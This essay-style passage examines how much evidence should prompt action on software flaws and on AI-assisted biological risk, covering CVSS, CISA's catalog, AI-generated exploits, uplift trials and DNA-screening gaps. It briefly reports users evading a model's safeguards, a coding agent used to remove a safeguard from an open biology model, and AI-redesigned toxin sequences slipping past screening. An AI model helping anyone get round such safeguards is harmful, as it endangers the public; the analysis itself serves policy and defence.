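| Yes | Yes | Partial | 14 days | 3 days |
| Yes | Yes | Total | 3 days | 3 days, plus investigation |

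Evidence of exploitation shortens the deadline in seven of the eight rows, sometimes from the next major upgrade, which could be years away, to two weeks. In the last row, the agency gets three days either way. That deadline applies if strangers can reach the machine and an attacker could automate the attack and take the machine over completely, even if nobody has exploited the flaw or published a PoC.

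The table has no column for PoCs, but a PoC can still affect the result. An exploit that runs without human help and takes full control of a test machine is good evidence for two of the four answers. If the Node.js flaw could be exploited this way, the new rules would have set a three-day deadline in October for servers open to the public, before CISA had confirmed any attack.

Only evidence of an attack can justify the investigation in the right-hand column. If attackers are already using a flaw, they may have broken in before the patch arrived, and installing it won't remove them, so agencies must also look for signs of a break-in. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* summarizes CISA's recommended schedule. Under that schedule, staff start within two hours of the KEV listing and report their findings within three days.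 They copy the machine's memory before they patch, since switching the machine off would erase it.

Several people doubt that agencies can keep to these deadlines. The law firm Wiley, in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), called them "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic". Agencies may also lack answers to the four questions. CISA says it publishes the catalog, automation and control answers for every CVE ID, but Garrity, in *Helping Federal Agencies Meet CISA’s Accelerated Remediation Timelines*, reported that only 45.8 percent of flaws had such ratings when the directive came out. He works for VulnCheck, which sells the missing ratings, so he has an interest in the gap, but others can easily check the figure.

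### How scoring systems treat a PoC

Most organizations aren't bound by CISA's deadlines. Many prioritize patches using the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates a flaw's severity from 0 to 10. FIRST, an international association of security teams, maintains the system. The basic score describes how bad the flaw could be, and an optional adjustment accounts for how far anyone has got in exploiting it.

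FIRST's *CVSS v3.1 Specification Document* defines four levels for that adjustment: Unproven, Proof-of-Concept, Functional and High. They mostly describe the quality of the exploit code. Proof-of-concept code may need "substantial modification by a skilled attacker", while Functional code works in most situations. A flaw can be rated High without any attack if reliable code that runs by itself is widely available.

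Version 4.0 of FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* has three levels of exploit maturity. A flaw is rated Attacked, the highest level, if there is a report of an attempted attack or a toolkit, public or private, that makes attempts easier. Proof-of-Concept is the next level, for flaws with public exploit code but no known attacks, and Unreported is the lowest.

In CVSS version 3.1, a flaw that an attacker can exploit over a network, without a login or any help from a user, to gain complete control of the vulnerable system has a base score of 9.8. Version 3.1 multiplies this score by a factor that depends on the evidence for an exploit: 1 for High, 0.97 for Functional, 0.94 for Proof-of-Concept or 0.91 for Unproven. It then rounds up to one decimal place, so a PoC gives 9.8 × 0.94 = 9.212, or 9.3. Version 4.0 looks up the score for each combination in a table instead of multiplying.

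| Evidence | Version 3.1 | Version 4.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks, or an easy-to-use tool | 9.8 (High) | 9.3 (Attacked) |
| Code that works in most situations | 9.6 (Functional) | no separate level |
| Public PoC only | 9.3 | 8.9 |
| Nothing | 9.0 (Unproven) | 8.1 (Unreported) |

These small differences matter because both versions call a flaw "critical" at 9.0 or above. In version 3.1, this flaw is critical even if no exploit exists. In version 4.0, it is critical only at the Attacked level, and with a PoC it scores just below 9.0. An organization that patches critical flaws first would therefore prioritize this flaw on the strength of a PoC under version 3.1 but not under version 4.0.

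Often nobody fills in the evidence, and both versions of CVSS then assume the worst, so a flaw the scorer knows nothing about gets the same score as it would if it were under attack. CISA's catalog leaves a flaw off the list until someone produces evidence. People therefore look for reasons to lower a flaw's priority under CVSS and to raise it under the catalog. The working group behind CVSS recommends adding threat information to the basic score, which CVSS SIG's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* describes as "worst-case severity".

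CISA's deadlines grew out of a different system, Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), which replaces the score with a decision tree. In the version CISA has used since 2022, the first branch depends on whether the state of exploitation is "none", "public PoC" or "active". Later branches depend on whether attacks can be automated, how much control they give the attacker, and how much the affected system matters to the organization's work and the public's well-being. The result is one of four instructions, in order of increasing urgency: Track, Track*, Attend or Act.

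If an attacker could automate attacks on a flaw and gain total control, and the system is of medium importance, the SSVC tree gives Track when there is no exploit, Track* (watch the flaw more closely) when there is a public PoC, and Act (fix it as soon as possible) when attacks are under way. The tree never gives Act without active exploitation.

NVD's *CVE-2025-54236*, the US government's database entry for a flaw in the online-shop software Adobe Commerce, gives an example of CISA's ratings. CISA rated exploitation as active, automation as possible and the attacker's control as total. An online shop has to be open to the public, so under the 2026 directive an agency running one would have three days to patch the flaw and look for intruders. The directive keeps SSVC's questions about automation and control, but its only test for exploitation is whether the flaw is in the catalog, so "public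 PoC" is no longer an answer.

### Two tests in European law

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, covers most products with digital parts, from baby monitors to operating systems. A PoC is enough to meet one of the Act's tests, but another requires an actual attack.

From December 2027, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will let makers sell a digital product only if it comes "without known exploitable vulnerabilities". The Act defines an exploitable vulnerability as one that an adversary could effectively use under practical operating conditions, even if nobody has used it yet. A PoC that works only with the product's protections turned off might not count, but a working exploit against a normally configured product almost certainly would. The Act also requires regular security testing, so makers can't avoid the rule by not looking for vulnerabilities.

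The second test has applied since September 11, 2026. A maker that learns of an "actively exploited" vulnerability in its product must send an early warning to a national response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, within 24 hours. Fuller details are due within 72 hours, and a final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available. To count a vulnerability as actively exploited, the Act requires reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited it in a system without the owner's permission. This definition is close to CISA's wording for the KEV catalog. The Act's preamble says that makers need not report vulnerabilities that researchers find through good-faith testing.

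It makes sense to ask for more evidence before an emergency report than before a sale. The maker can check a product before selling it, and a buyer is better off without the flaw whether or not anyone has exploited it. Emergency reports go to a few officials, who would have trouble spotting an attack among thousands of laboratory findings. Reporting is also risky. In an open letter in October 2023, dozens of security experts warned that a government store of unpatched flaws would be a target for hackers and a temptation for intelligence services. The risk would be greater if makers had to report every flaw with a PoC.

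### How well does a PoC predict an attack?

If PoCs reliably came before attacks, there would be little reason to wait for the attacks. Luca Allodi and Fabio Massacci tested whether they do in *Comparing Vulnerability Severity and Exploits Using Case-Control Studies* (2014), using a method that doctors used to link smoking with lung cancer. They compared vulnerabilities that the security company Symantec had seen in real attacks with similar ones it had not, and checked which group more often had a high CVSS score, a public PoC, or an exploit for sale on the black market.

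Fixing flaws because of a high CVSS score was about as useful as picking them at random. A public PoC was a significantly better guide, and a black-market exploit was the best of the three. This makes sense because criminals pay for exploits they expect to use, while researchers publish PoCs for many other reasons. But Symantec mostly protected ordinary Windows computers, so the data are better evidence about mass attacks on popular software than about spying on a few chosen targets. The criminal market has also changed greatly since then.

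The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which FIRST also runs, uses such clues to estimate the probability that someone will try to exploit a given flaw in the next 30 days. It updates the estimate daily. *Exploit Prediction Scoring System* (2021), by Jay Jacobs, Sasha Romanosky and colleagues, described the first version, which made forecasts for 12 months ahead. That version was a logistic regression, a formula in which each feature of a flaw multiplies the odds of exploitation by a fixed amount. Other things being equal, published PoC code multiplied the odds by about 4.5, and a ready-made exploit in an attack tool by about 7.4. Current versions use over a thousand features and a more flexible model.

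EPSS is trained on attacks that sensors have detected. Jericho points out that the EPSS data include attempts as well as successes. EPSS is therefore good at predicting noisy attacks on many machines, but it gets little data from an intruder who quietly uses a flaw against one company.

Any forecast also depends on how common attacks are. According to FIRST, between 2 and 7 percent of published vulnerabilities are ever seen exploited. CISA's catalog lists 1,814, well under 1 percent of the more than 300,000 flaws with CVE IDs, but it includes only flaws that have a remedy and whose exploitation CISA has confirmed.

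An invented example shows what a PoC adds. Suppose that attackers exploit 5 percent of flaws, and that public exploit code exists for 40 percent of those and for 4 percent of the rest. Out of 1,000 flaws, 50 are attacked, and 20 of these have public code. Of the 950 that nobody attacks, 38 have public code. So 58 flaws have code, and attackers exploit 20 of them, or about 34 percent. In the form of Bayes' rule:

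P(attacked | code) = (0.05 × 0.40) / (0.05 × 0.40 + 0.95 × 0.04) ≈ 0.34

Public code raises the probability of attack from 5 to 34 percent, which is a good reason to patch those 58 flaws early, although about two thirds of them are never attacked. Attackers also exploit 30 of the 942 flaws without code, or about 3 percent. Those 30 make up most of the 50 attacked flaws, so an organization that waited for a PoC would be late for most of the attacks.

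Whether a 34 percent chance is high enough to justify patching depends on how disruptive the patch is and how much harm an attack would do. A 3 percent chance may be enough to justify an automatic update on a laptop, but 34 percent may not be enough if the patch requires shutting down a factory for a day.

Many attacks come before any of these signals. VulnCheck identified 884 vulnerabilities whose exploitation first came to light in 2025, and for about 29 percent of them the evidence dated from on or before the day the CVE record was published. Most defenders had not yet heard of those flaws, so they could not have used a public PoC as a warning. VulnCheck's catalog is larger than CISA's partly because VulnCheck accepts evidence that CISA doesn't.

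CISA has also been adding more flaws to its own catalog. KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026) counted 324 additions in 2026 up to November 27, compared with 224 for 2025. The count alone can't establish whether attackers have become busier, because researchers are also publishing many more vulnerabilities and security companies may be detecting attacks they would once have missed.

### What happens when PoCs become cheap?

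A PoC used to be informative partly because someone skilled had to find the flaw interesting enough to spend days or weeks on it, and attackers were often interested in the same flaws. AI models have greatly reduced the effort required. In *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (2025), Saad Ullah and colleagues gave a team of AI agents the public descriptions of 841 known vulnerabilities. For 428 of these, the agents rebuilt the vulnerable software and produced an exploit that passed an automatic check, at an average cost of $2.77 per vulnerability. Models have improved a great deal since then.

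Suppose that in the earlier example, AI tools produce public PoC code for 90 percent of the flaws that attackers exploit and 80 percent of the rest. Out of 1,000 flaws, 45 of the 50 attacked ones have code, but so do 760 of the other 950. A flaw with code then has a 45 in 805 chance of attack, or about 5.6 percent, barely higher than the 5 percent for flaws in general. Each PoC still proves that its flaw is real, but it is now little help in deciding which flaw to patch first.

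Exploits that are easy to produce also help attackers, so the 5 percent would probably rise. If it doubled to 10 percent, a flaw with code would have a 90 in 810 chance of attack, or about 11 percent. That is lower than the original 34 percent, even though there would be twice as many attacks. An organization that tracked only how well PoCs predict attacks could mistakenly think that the danger was falling.

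Many of the new PoCs also don't work. On December 3, 2025, the developers of React, a popular toolkit for building websites, announced a flaw that let strangers run code on a server with a single request. Supposed PoCs appeared online within hours. Lachlan Davidson, who had found the flaw, warned that several of them worked only if a site's programmers had deliberately exposed dangerous functions, which the real attack didn't need. A defender who tested a vulnerable server with one of these scripts could conclude that it was safe.

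Attackers used the broken scripts as well. Amazon's security team reported that hacking groups linked to China began trying to exploit the flaw within hours, and that many attempts used public PoCs that could not work against a real site. One attacker sent 116 requests over nearly an hour, apparently adjusting the code each time it failed. CISA added the flaw to its catalog on December 5. Working exploits also existed by then, but the episode shows that even a bad PoC can be followed by an attack, since people can use it to work out where to look.

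Some fake PoCs contain malicious code aimed at whoever downloads them. In a 2022 study, Soufian El Yadmani and colleagues examined about 47,000 collections of exploit code on GitHub and found hundreds of this kind. The usual victims are security staff and students who want to test a new exploit quickly. They can protect themselves by reading the code first and running it on an isolated machine, but these precautions take up some of the time the PoC was supposed to save.

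Software maintainers have the opposite problem of too many reports to check. Daniel Stenberg leads the development of curl, a free program that billions of devices use to transfer data. In 2019 the project started a bug bounty, which paid people more than $100,000 in total for reporting 87 real vulnerabilities. Then people began sending in reports that AI models had written. One report in May 2025 described an attack in detail and included what looked like output from a debugging tool, but it referred to a function that doesn't exist in curl. Stenberg said the share of reports that described real vulnerabilities had fallen from above 15 percent in earlier years to below 5 percent in 2025. He ended the bounty at the end of January 2026, though anyone can still report a flaw without payment.

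Part of the problem was that the people behind the false reports had not checked them. They left that work to curl's small group of volunteers, who could spend hours on a report that took a few minutes to generate. In September 2025 Stenberg had praised a researcher who used AI tools but checked the results before sending them. The researcher found a long list of mistakes in curl, which led to about 50 fixes.

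A project can move that work back to the sender by accepting only PoCs that run automatically. The sender supplies a script, and the project's computers run it in isolation against both the current program and a copy with the suspected mistake corrected. A person reads the report only if the current program misbehaves and the corrected copy does not. A report about an invented function would fail this test in seconds. Curl's volunteers would still have to review the reports that pass, and more reports will pass as AI models improve.

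## What evidence is demanded about AI and biological weapons?

A software project can check a PoC by running it, but nobody can check as directly whether a chatbot's advice would help someone make a biological weapon. Even with accurate advice, a person still has to get the materials, do the work by hand and notice when something has gone wrong. Testing the whole process would be dangerous and illegal, so people disagree about which partial test is good enough. Many ask for "real-world" evidence, a phrase used for three different demands.

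The most literal demand is for an observed attack, or at least a plot, in which someone used an AI model to make a biological weapon. A second demand is for measured uplift, shown by an experiment in which people with the model complete more of the work in realistic conditions than people without it. A third is for proof of marginal risk, which is the danger the model adds to that already posed by search engines, textbooks and other AI models.

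Uplift and marginal risk are easy to confuse. In the earlier example, a chatbot raised the share of untrained people who could complete a dangerous procedure from 5 to 15 in 100. If 13 in 100 could already do it with a free AI model that anyone can download, the chatbot's uplift over a search engine is still ten percentage points, but its uplift over the free model is only two. Estimating risk from either number also requires knowing how many people would try.

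Very few people in this debate explicitly say they would wait for an attack. The complaint that they do comes mostly from arguments over legislation, where "evidence" can mean any of the three.

### The fight over SB 1047

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill covering AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, and take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon made with the model's help.

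Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the science committee of the US House of Representatives, wrote to the bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, earlier that month. She objected that the bill lacked a sound basis in evidence and concentrated on hypothetical dangers while neglecting demonstrable ones, such as misinformation, discrimination and deepfakes. This comes fairly close to a demand for observed harm, because her examples of demonstrable dangers had all hurt people already. But she also argued that the science of testing AI models was too young to support the bill's requirements, an objection that better tests could answer without anyone being attacked.

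Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, though his veto message agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur". He objected that the bill selected models by their size and cost, which could give the public a false sense of security because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He wanted rules based on an empirical analysis of where AI systems and their capabilities were heading.

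Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues had set out the most careful version of the marginal-risk demand that February, in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. The paper covers models whose weights, the numbers that determine a model's behavior, anyone can download. Its method has six steps, none of which requires an attack. An analyst names the threat, estimates the risk that exists without these models, looks at existing defenses, gathers evidence of the risk the models add, considers how easily society could defend against that added risk, and states the remaining uncertainties. The paper concluded that research at the time, including research on biological weapons, was not good enough to establish the marginal risk.

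The comparison with existing tools is reasonable. If half of all novices could make a dangerous virus with a search engine, restricting chatbots would do little to stop them. People who want early action also accept the comparison. Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, say it is important to consider what a model adds to existing technologies such as search engines. They also want developers to evaluate models for the most serious dangers, such as pandemics, before release.

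But the answer depends heavily on what one compares a model with. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial of whether the AI company's new model, Beam, gave novices more help than Kimi K3, a Chinese model, in planning how to reconstruct a virus. Nobody did any laboratory work, and graders checked each written plan for 14 features it would need to succeed. The result was not statistically significant, and one participant was a large outlier. Reflection concluded that neither model offers novices "material bio uplift", but a trial this small is weak support for that, since it could easily have missed a real effect.

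Another problem is that comparing each new model only with the latest rival can hide how much the total risk has grown. Suppose that 5 in 100 novices succeed with a search engine, and that five companies in turn release models, each of which helps 2 more in 100 succeed than the one before. Each company can truthfully report a marginal risk of two percentage points, but after the fifth release 15 in 100 novices succeed, three times as many as at the start. A developer can avoid this problem by also comparing its model with a fixed baseline, such as the internet without AI.

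### The case against waiting

In January 2025, the *International AI Safety Report*, written by about a hundred experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, called the general problem an "evidence dilemma". If governments act before the evidence is strong, their measures may turn out to be useless or unnecessary, but if they wait, a capability may arrive too quickly for them to prepare.

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell agreed that evidence should inform policy, but argued that requiring a high standard of proof before any regulation would make governments systematically neglect certain risks. AI companies hold much of the evidence and choose what to disclose, and researchers find it easier to study harms that have happened before than new ones. They also pointed out that the tobacco industry used calls for more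 research to delay regulation for decades. They proposed that the first AI rules aim to produce evidence, for instance by requiring developers to document their models and give outside researchers access.

This is a good answer to someone who wants measured uplift, because the companies have the models and the test results. It wouldn't satisfy someone who demands an attack as evidence, but the veto message shows that such people are rare.

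After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics to advise on what California should do instead. Their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (June 2025) argued that evidence includes modeling, experiments and historical experience as well as observed harm. They wrote that people can reliably predict a nuclear weapon would do great damage without watching one explode. The example is sound but only partly fits the AI question. A pandemic virus would clearly do great damage, but it is uncertain whether a chatbot would enable an untrained person to make one, and experts have not been very good at predicting that.

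In September 2025 Newsom signed a narrower law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. The law is close to what Casper and colleagues had asked for.

### 153 novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of uplift in a real laboratory, which ran from June to August 2025 in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, the participants worked without guidance on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus they tried to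 make was a harmless one that laboratories use to carry genes into cells.

The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The trial therefore tested what the models could do rather than what a member of the public could get from them. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

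The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The risk ratio, or the success rate with AI divided by the rate without it, was 0.79, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. So the result is compatible with AI having cut the success rate by about three quarters or having multiplied it by more than two and a half.

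The interval is wide because so few participants finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it, a difference that 150 people would have been enough to detect. At the rates they observed, a trial of this size would detect a doubling of the odds of success only about 36 percent of the time.

The other results were somewhat better for the AI group. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3 percent of the internet group. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance, but it was significant among people who attended nearly every session. The researchers also split the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the AI group than of the internet group succeeded. A statistical model combining all five tasks estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical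 task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. This combined analysis wasn't part of the original plan, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

One reason the models didn't help more is that they often gave participants wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Four in ten people in the AI group never uploaded a photo, although a photo might have helped a model identify the mistake. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because watching someone handle cells teaches a beginner more than reading about it.

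The trial was easier than a real attempt in some ways, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants didn't have to join the tasks into one continuous project. It was harder in others, because participants had only eight weeks and many were inexperienced at getting help from AI. The trial tested models from summer 2025, which are now several generations old. It is good evidence that those models did not turn most novices into competent virologists, but much weaker evidence about the models on sale in December 2026.

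### Larger effects on a computer

Uplift is much easier to find outside the laboratory. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) describes an experiment in which novices answered biology questions and did coding exercises, with or without AI. AI raised their accuracy from about 5 percent to over 17 percent. On one test of practical virology, their average score rose from 5.1 to 27.7 percent.

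The widely repeated result of this experiment is that AI made novices "4.16 times more accurate". This number appears to be an odds ratio. At 5 percent accuracy, the odds of a correct answer are 0.05 / 0.95, or about 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives odds of 0.219, which correspond to an accuracy of about 18 percent, roughly three and a half times the original. The effect is still large and statistically solid.

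The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) calls the evidence on whether AI helps with laboratory work mixed, and suggests that AI may help substantially more with digital analysis. It also suggests that people with some university training in biology may benefit more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Anthropic's 2026 tests of Claude Mythos Preview are consistent with this: biologists with PhDs scored an average of 0.64 out of 1 on planning exercises with AI and 0.37 with only the internet, though graders considered none of the plans fully workable.

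Experts are also harder to test in a laboratory. Luca Righetti, one of the novice trial's senior authors, described its lessons in a piece published by METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models. He notes that teams of experts are harder to recruit than novices, and that success is harder to define for new research than for an established procedure. A trial in which experts attempted something new and dangerous would also need much stricter oversight.

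### Is there always another objection?

People who worry about biological weapons complain that skeptics answer every positive test with a new objection. When AI models did well on biology exams, skeptics replied that the answers were already on the internet. Researchers then wrote questions that a search engine couldn't easily answer. In early 2025, according to METR, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. The next objection was that a novice might not know what to ask, or might be unable to carry out the advice.

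If the laboratory trial had found a large effect, skeptics could have pointed out that the researchers supplied the equipment, the virus was harmless, and the participants did not have to evade the police. Companies used to treat a model's low scores as evidence that it was safe, but when scores rose, they had no agreed way to treat the higher scores as evidence of danger.

Yet these objections can be sound. When researchers measured the gap that skeptics had pointed out between the test and the danger, they found it was large. Before the results came out, biology experts and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) estimated that 12 percent of the internet group and 27 percent of the AI group would complete the core tasks. Only 6.6 percent of the internet group and 5.2 percent of the AI group did. A prediction based on o3's score that novices would do much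 better in the laboratory would have been wrong about these novices.

Critics of a test raise a fair objection when they name a step on the way to harm that the test left out, because this suggests a better test. The objection becomes an excuse if no result would change their minds. One remedy is for everyone to commit themselves before seeing the results. Righetti found the published forecasts useful for this reason, and he recommends that companies think beforehand about which results would make them strengthen their safeguards.

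A second difficulty is time. Setting up the novice trial took four people more than a year, and it cost $1.9 million. Four new leading models came out while it was running. A company usually has days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, so it can't run such a trial before every release. METR's post proposes running large trials about twice a year and using quicker tests in between. This works only if a company can tighten its safeguards after a bad result, which it can do for a model on its own servers but not for one whose weights people have already downloaded.

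### From uplift to risk

Even a perfect trial would not measure the risk of an attack. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, an earlier report for the research organization GovAI, Righetti (2025) tried to calculate how a given amount of uplift would affect society. He considered only individuals or very small groups who might try to start an epidemic. His model multiplies the number of people with various levels of training by the share who could make a virus, the share who would escape detection, the share who would try in a given year, and the chance that an attack would start an epidemic.

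He supposed that AI enabled an additional 10 percent of people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped attackers plan. Without further safeguards, the chance of such an epidemic would then rise from 0.15 percent to 1.0 percent a year, causing about 12,000 additional deaths a year on average. His 90 percent range for the 1.0 percent estimate ran from 0.15 to 13 percent. Eleven reviewers, a mix of experts and forecasters, gave somewhat lower median estimates, with the chance rising from 0.1 to 0.6 percent.

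Most of this uncertainty would remain after a laboratory trial, which can supply only one of the model's inputs. The number of capable people who would want to start an epidemic has to be estimated from history and judgment. Forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* predicted that if a future trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely, so they didn't expect risk to rise in proportion to laboratory success. Someone who insists on proof of marginal risk and won't accept an estimate is therefore asking for something no experiment can provide.

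### Safeguards without an incident

AI companies have acted on much less evidence. In May 2025 Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections, which it calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Anthropic has described this as "a precautionary decision", as it had not established that the model was dangerous enough to need them. But the model's scores on tests related to biological and other weapons had improved so much that the company could no longer rule this out, as it had for earlier models. In a small trial run by Anthropic, people planning how to acquire a biological weapon scored 63 percent with the model and 25 percent without it.

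Under the ASL-3 standard, Anthropic had to identify the most likely ways AI could help someone obtain and use such a weapon, and significantly obstruct them. It still sold the model to the public, but with classifiers that blocked a narrow range of requests and with tighter security against theft of the model's weights.

OpenAI did much the same in July 2025 when it released ChatGPT agent, a system that could browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI's rules call for extra safeguards when a model has "High" capability in biology, meaning it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The company said it had no definitive evidence that the new system could do this, but chose to treat it as High anyway. Earlier that year, in a passage that Righetti quotes, it had warned that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to give such help.

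Neither company waited for an attack, and neither had results from a large laboratory trial. The novice trial, whose participants could use Claude Opus 4, later found no significant uplift. Anthropic's precaution was probably still not a mistake, because the trial could not exclude a doubling of the success rate, and the safeguards affected few ordinary users. Withholding the model altogether would have been much harder to defend on the same evidence. METR's post advises companies to develop safeguards before a trial shows that they are needed, because safeguards take months to build.

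According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the company's 2025 models were well below the level needed to meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research, but it cannot give the same assurance about its current models. It therefore released Claude Fable 5 with safeguards that restrict a wide range of biological questions, "out of an abundance of caution". Many of those questions are also useful for developing vaccines and drugs, so these precautions burden scientists more than earlier ones did.

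### Suspicious research, but no confirmed plot

As of early December 2026, there was apparently no publicly confirmed case of anyone using AI to prepare a biological attack, though there were cases involving other kinds of violence. The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism's *“Tell me how to make a bomb”: Terrorist use of conversational AI* (2026) opens with a teenager arrested in Montreal on suspicion of planning a school attack, who police allege may have used AI in the planning.

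The closest thing to an incident in biology is five cases that Anthropic published in September 2026. In one, scientists sought help with a grant application for work on making the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade the immune system. The applicants were civilian researchers, but the work was to take place at a military institute. In another, a researcher spent weeks using Claude to plan experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Two cases concerned toxins and venoms, and one concerned the family of viruses that includes smallpox. The users had evaded the company's ban on access from certain countries, and some had tried to get around its safeguards or disguise their work.

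All of this research could also serve medicine, and Anthropic says it does not assert that the scientists intended harm. It regards the cases as evidence that state-linked researchers want its models for dual-use work, not that a biological attack is imminent. Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense, went further, calling the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using AI (Volz, 2026, *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, *New York Times*). The published details don't establish that the scientists were developing weapons. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told Volz that the company does not know whether the chikungunya research "was meant to be weaponised".

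The cases would not satisfy a strict demand for an observed attack, and they don't measure uplift. In the bird flu case, Anthropic judged that its weaker models had given limited help, mostly clerical. But the cases are evidence of who is looking for this kind of help and how hard they will work to get it, which laboratory trials can't reveal. Anthropic also found the chikungunya case because of its precautions, when a safety classifier blocked the grant application in May 2026 and prompted the company to investigate.

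## What happened when biologists demonstrated weaknesses?

People have acted on several proofs of concept in biology without waiting for an attack. In 2023, a demonstration on a computer led the makers of DNA-screening software to patch their products within about two weeks. But in 2012, a laboratory demonstration led flu researchers to pause a line of work for a year, while officials and journal editors argued over whether the results should be published.

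One hypothesis is that demonstrating a weakness leads to a fast fix when a named defender controls a system that can be changed, and to an argument when nobody does.

### Nothing to patch

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu in much the same way as people. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passed between people, and some virologists thought it would never spread easily among them. The experiments made that harder to believe, but they didn't establish that the altered viruses would spread among people, which nobody could ethically test. None of the ferrets that caught the altered viruses through the air died.

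In December 2011 a US advisory board asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to leave out details that would let others repeat the work. The next month, leading flu researchers announced a 60-day pause, which lasted a year. The board changed its mind in March 2012 after seeing revised versions of the two papers, and the journals had published both by June. The US government also adopted a policy of reviewing research of this kind that it funded.

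In a second pause, from October 2014 to December 2017, the US government stopped new funding for experiments that might make the influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. This pause is weaker evidence of what a demonstration can achieve, because it came just after a series of accidents with dangerous microbes at federal laboratories.

Hardly anyone is immune to viruses like H5N1, and nobody could patch that weakness. Officials had some control over the papers and the laboratories, so they argued about those.

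The virologist David Evans and his team at the University of Alberta made horsepox virus from DNA bought from a commercial supplier, and the work became public in 2017. Horsepox is a relative of smallpox, which no longer exists outside two high-security laboratories. The experiment suggested that a skilled team might be able to make smallpox without a sample. A drug company paid $100,000 for the work, according to *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Viral Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2026), a commentary that treats it as a turning point for biosecurity. Evans's team did not make smallpox, and other scientists had built the much smaller poliovirus from synthetic DNA in 2002, so people could reasonably disagree about how much the experiment added, and they also argued about whether Evans should have done it.

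In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues, who used AI to look for new medicines, reported having their software look for nerve agents instead. In under six hours it proposed 40,000 molecules, according to Michigan Public's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows* (2025). The list included VX, a known chemical weapon, which is some evidence that the software could find real poisons. It also included unknown molecules that the software predicted would be even more toxic, but the researchers didn't make any of them or publish their structures. David Relman, a Stanford researcher, summed up their message as "we're telling you all about this as a warning." The warning had no obvious recipient, because many groups had similar software and none could change everyone else's.

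More recently, *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, a 2026 GovAI case study by Righetti, Lukosiute and Black, reported that a person with no background in biology had used an AI coding agent to undo a safeguard in a biological AI model that anyone can download. But the three researchers judged the present risk low and offered to delay publication by up to 90 days.

### Paraphrased proteins

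A researcher who wants to study a protein usually orders the DNA that encodes it from a company such as Twist Bioscience. Companies that screen their orders check who the customer is and compare the requested sequence with those of known toxins and pathogens. Until recently, this comparison depended on a dangerous protein having a sequence similar to one found in nature.

A protein is a chain of amino acids. Their order determines the shape the chain folds into, which largely determines what the protein does. However, quite different chains can fold into similar shapes. AI design tools are good at finding such chains, which is useful for making medicines, but software that looks for familiar sequences can miss them.

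In the fall of 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, wanted a concrete example for a workshop on AI and biosecurity. He and his colleague Bruce Wittmann used openly available design tools to write thousands of variants of ricin, a poison found in castor beans. The tools changed the amino acids but tried to keep the shape, which the two compared to paraphrasing a sentence. Then they asked Twist and another large supplier, Integrated DNA Technologies, whether their screening would catch the variants. Almost all of them got through. They passed "like a hot knife through butter", Jacob Beal recalled in The Tech's *Preventing the next bioweapon* (2025). Beal works at RTX BBN Technologies, which makes one of the screening programs.

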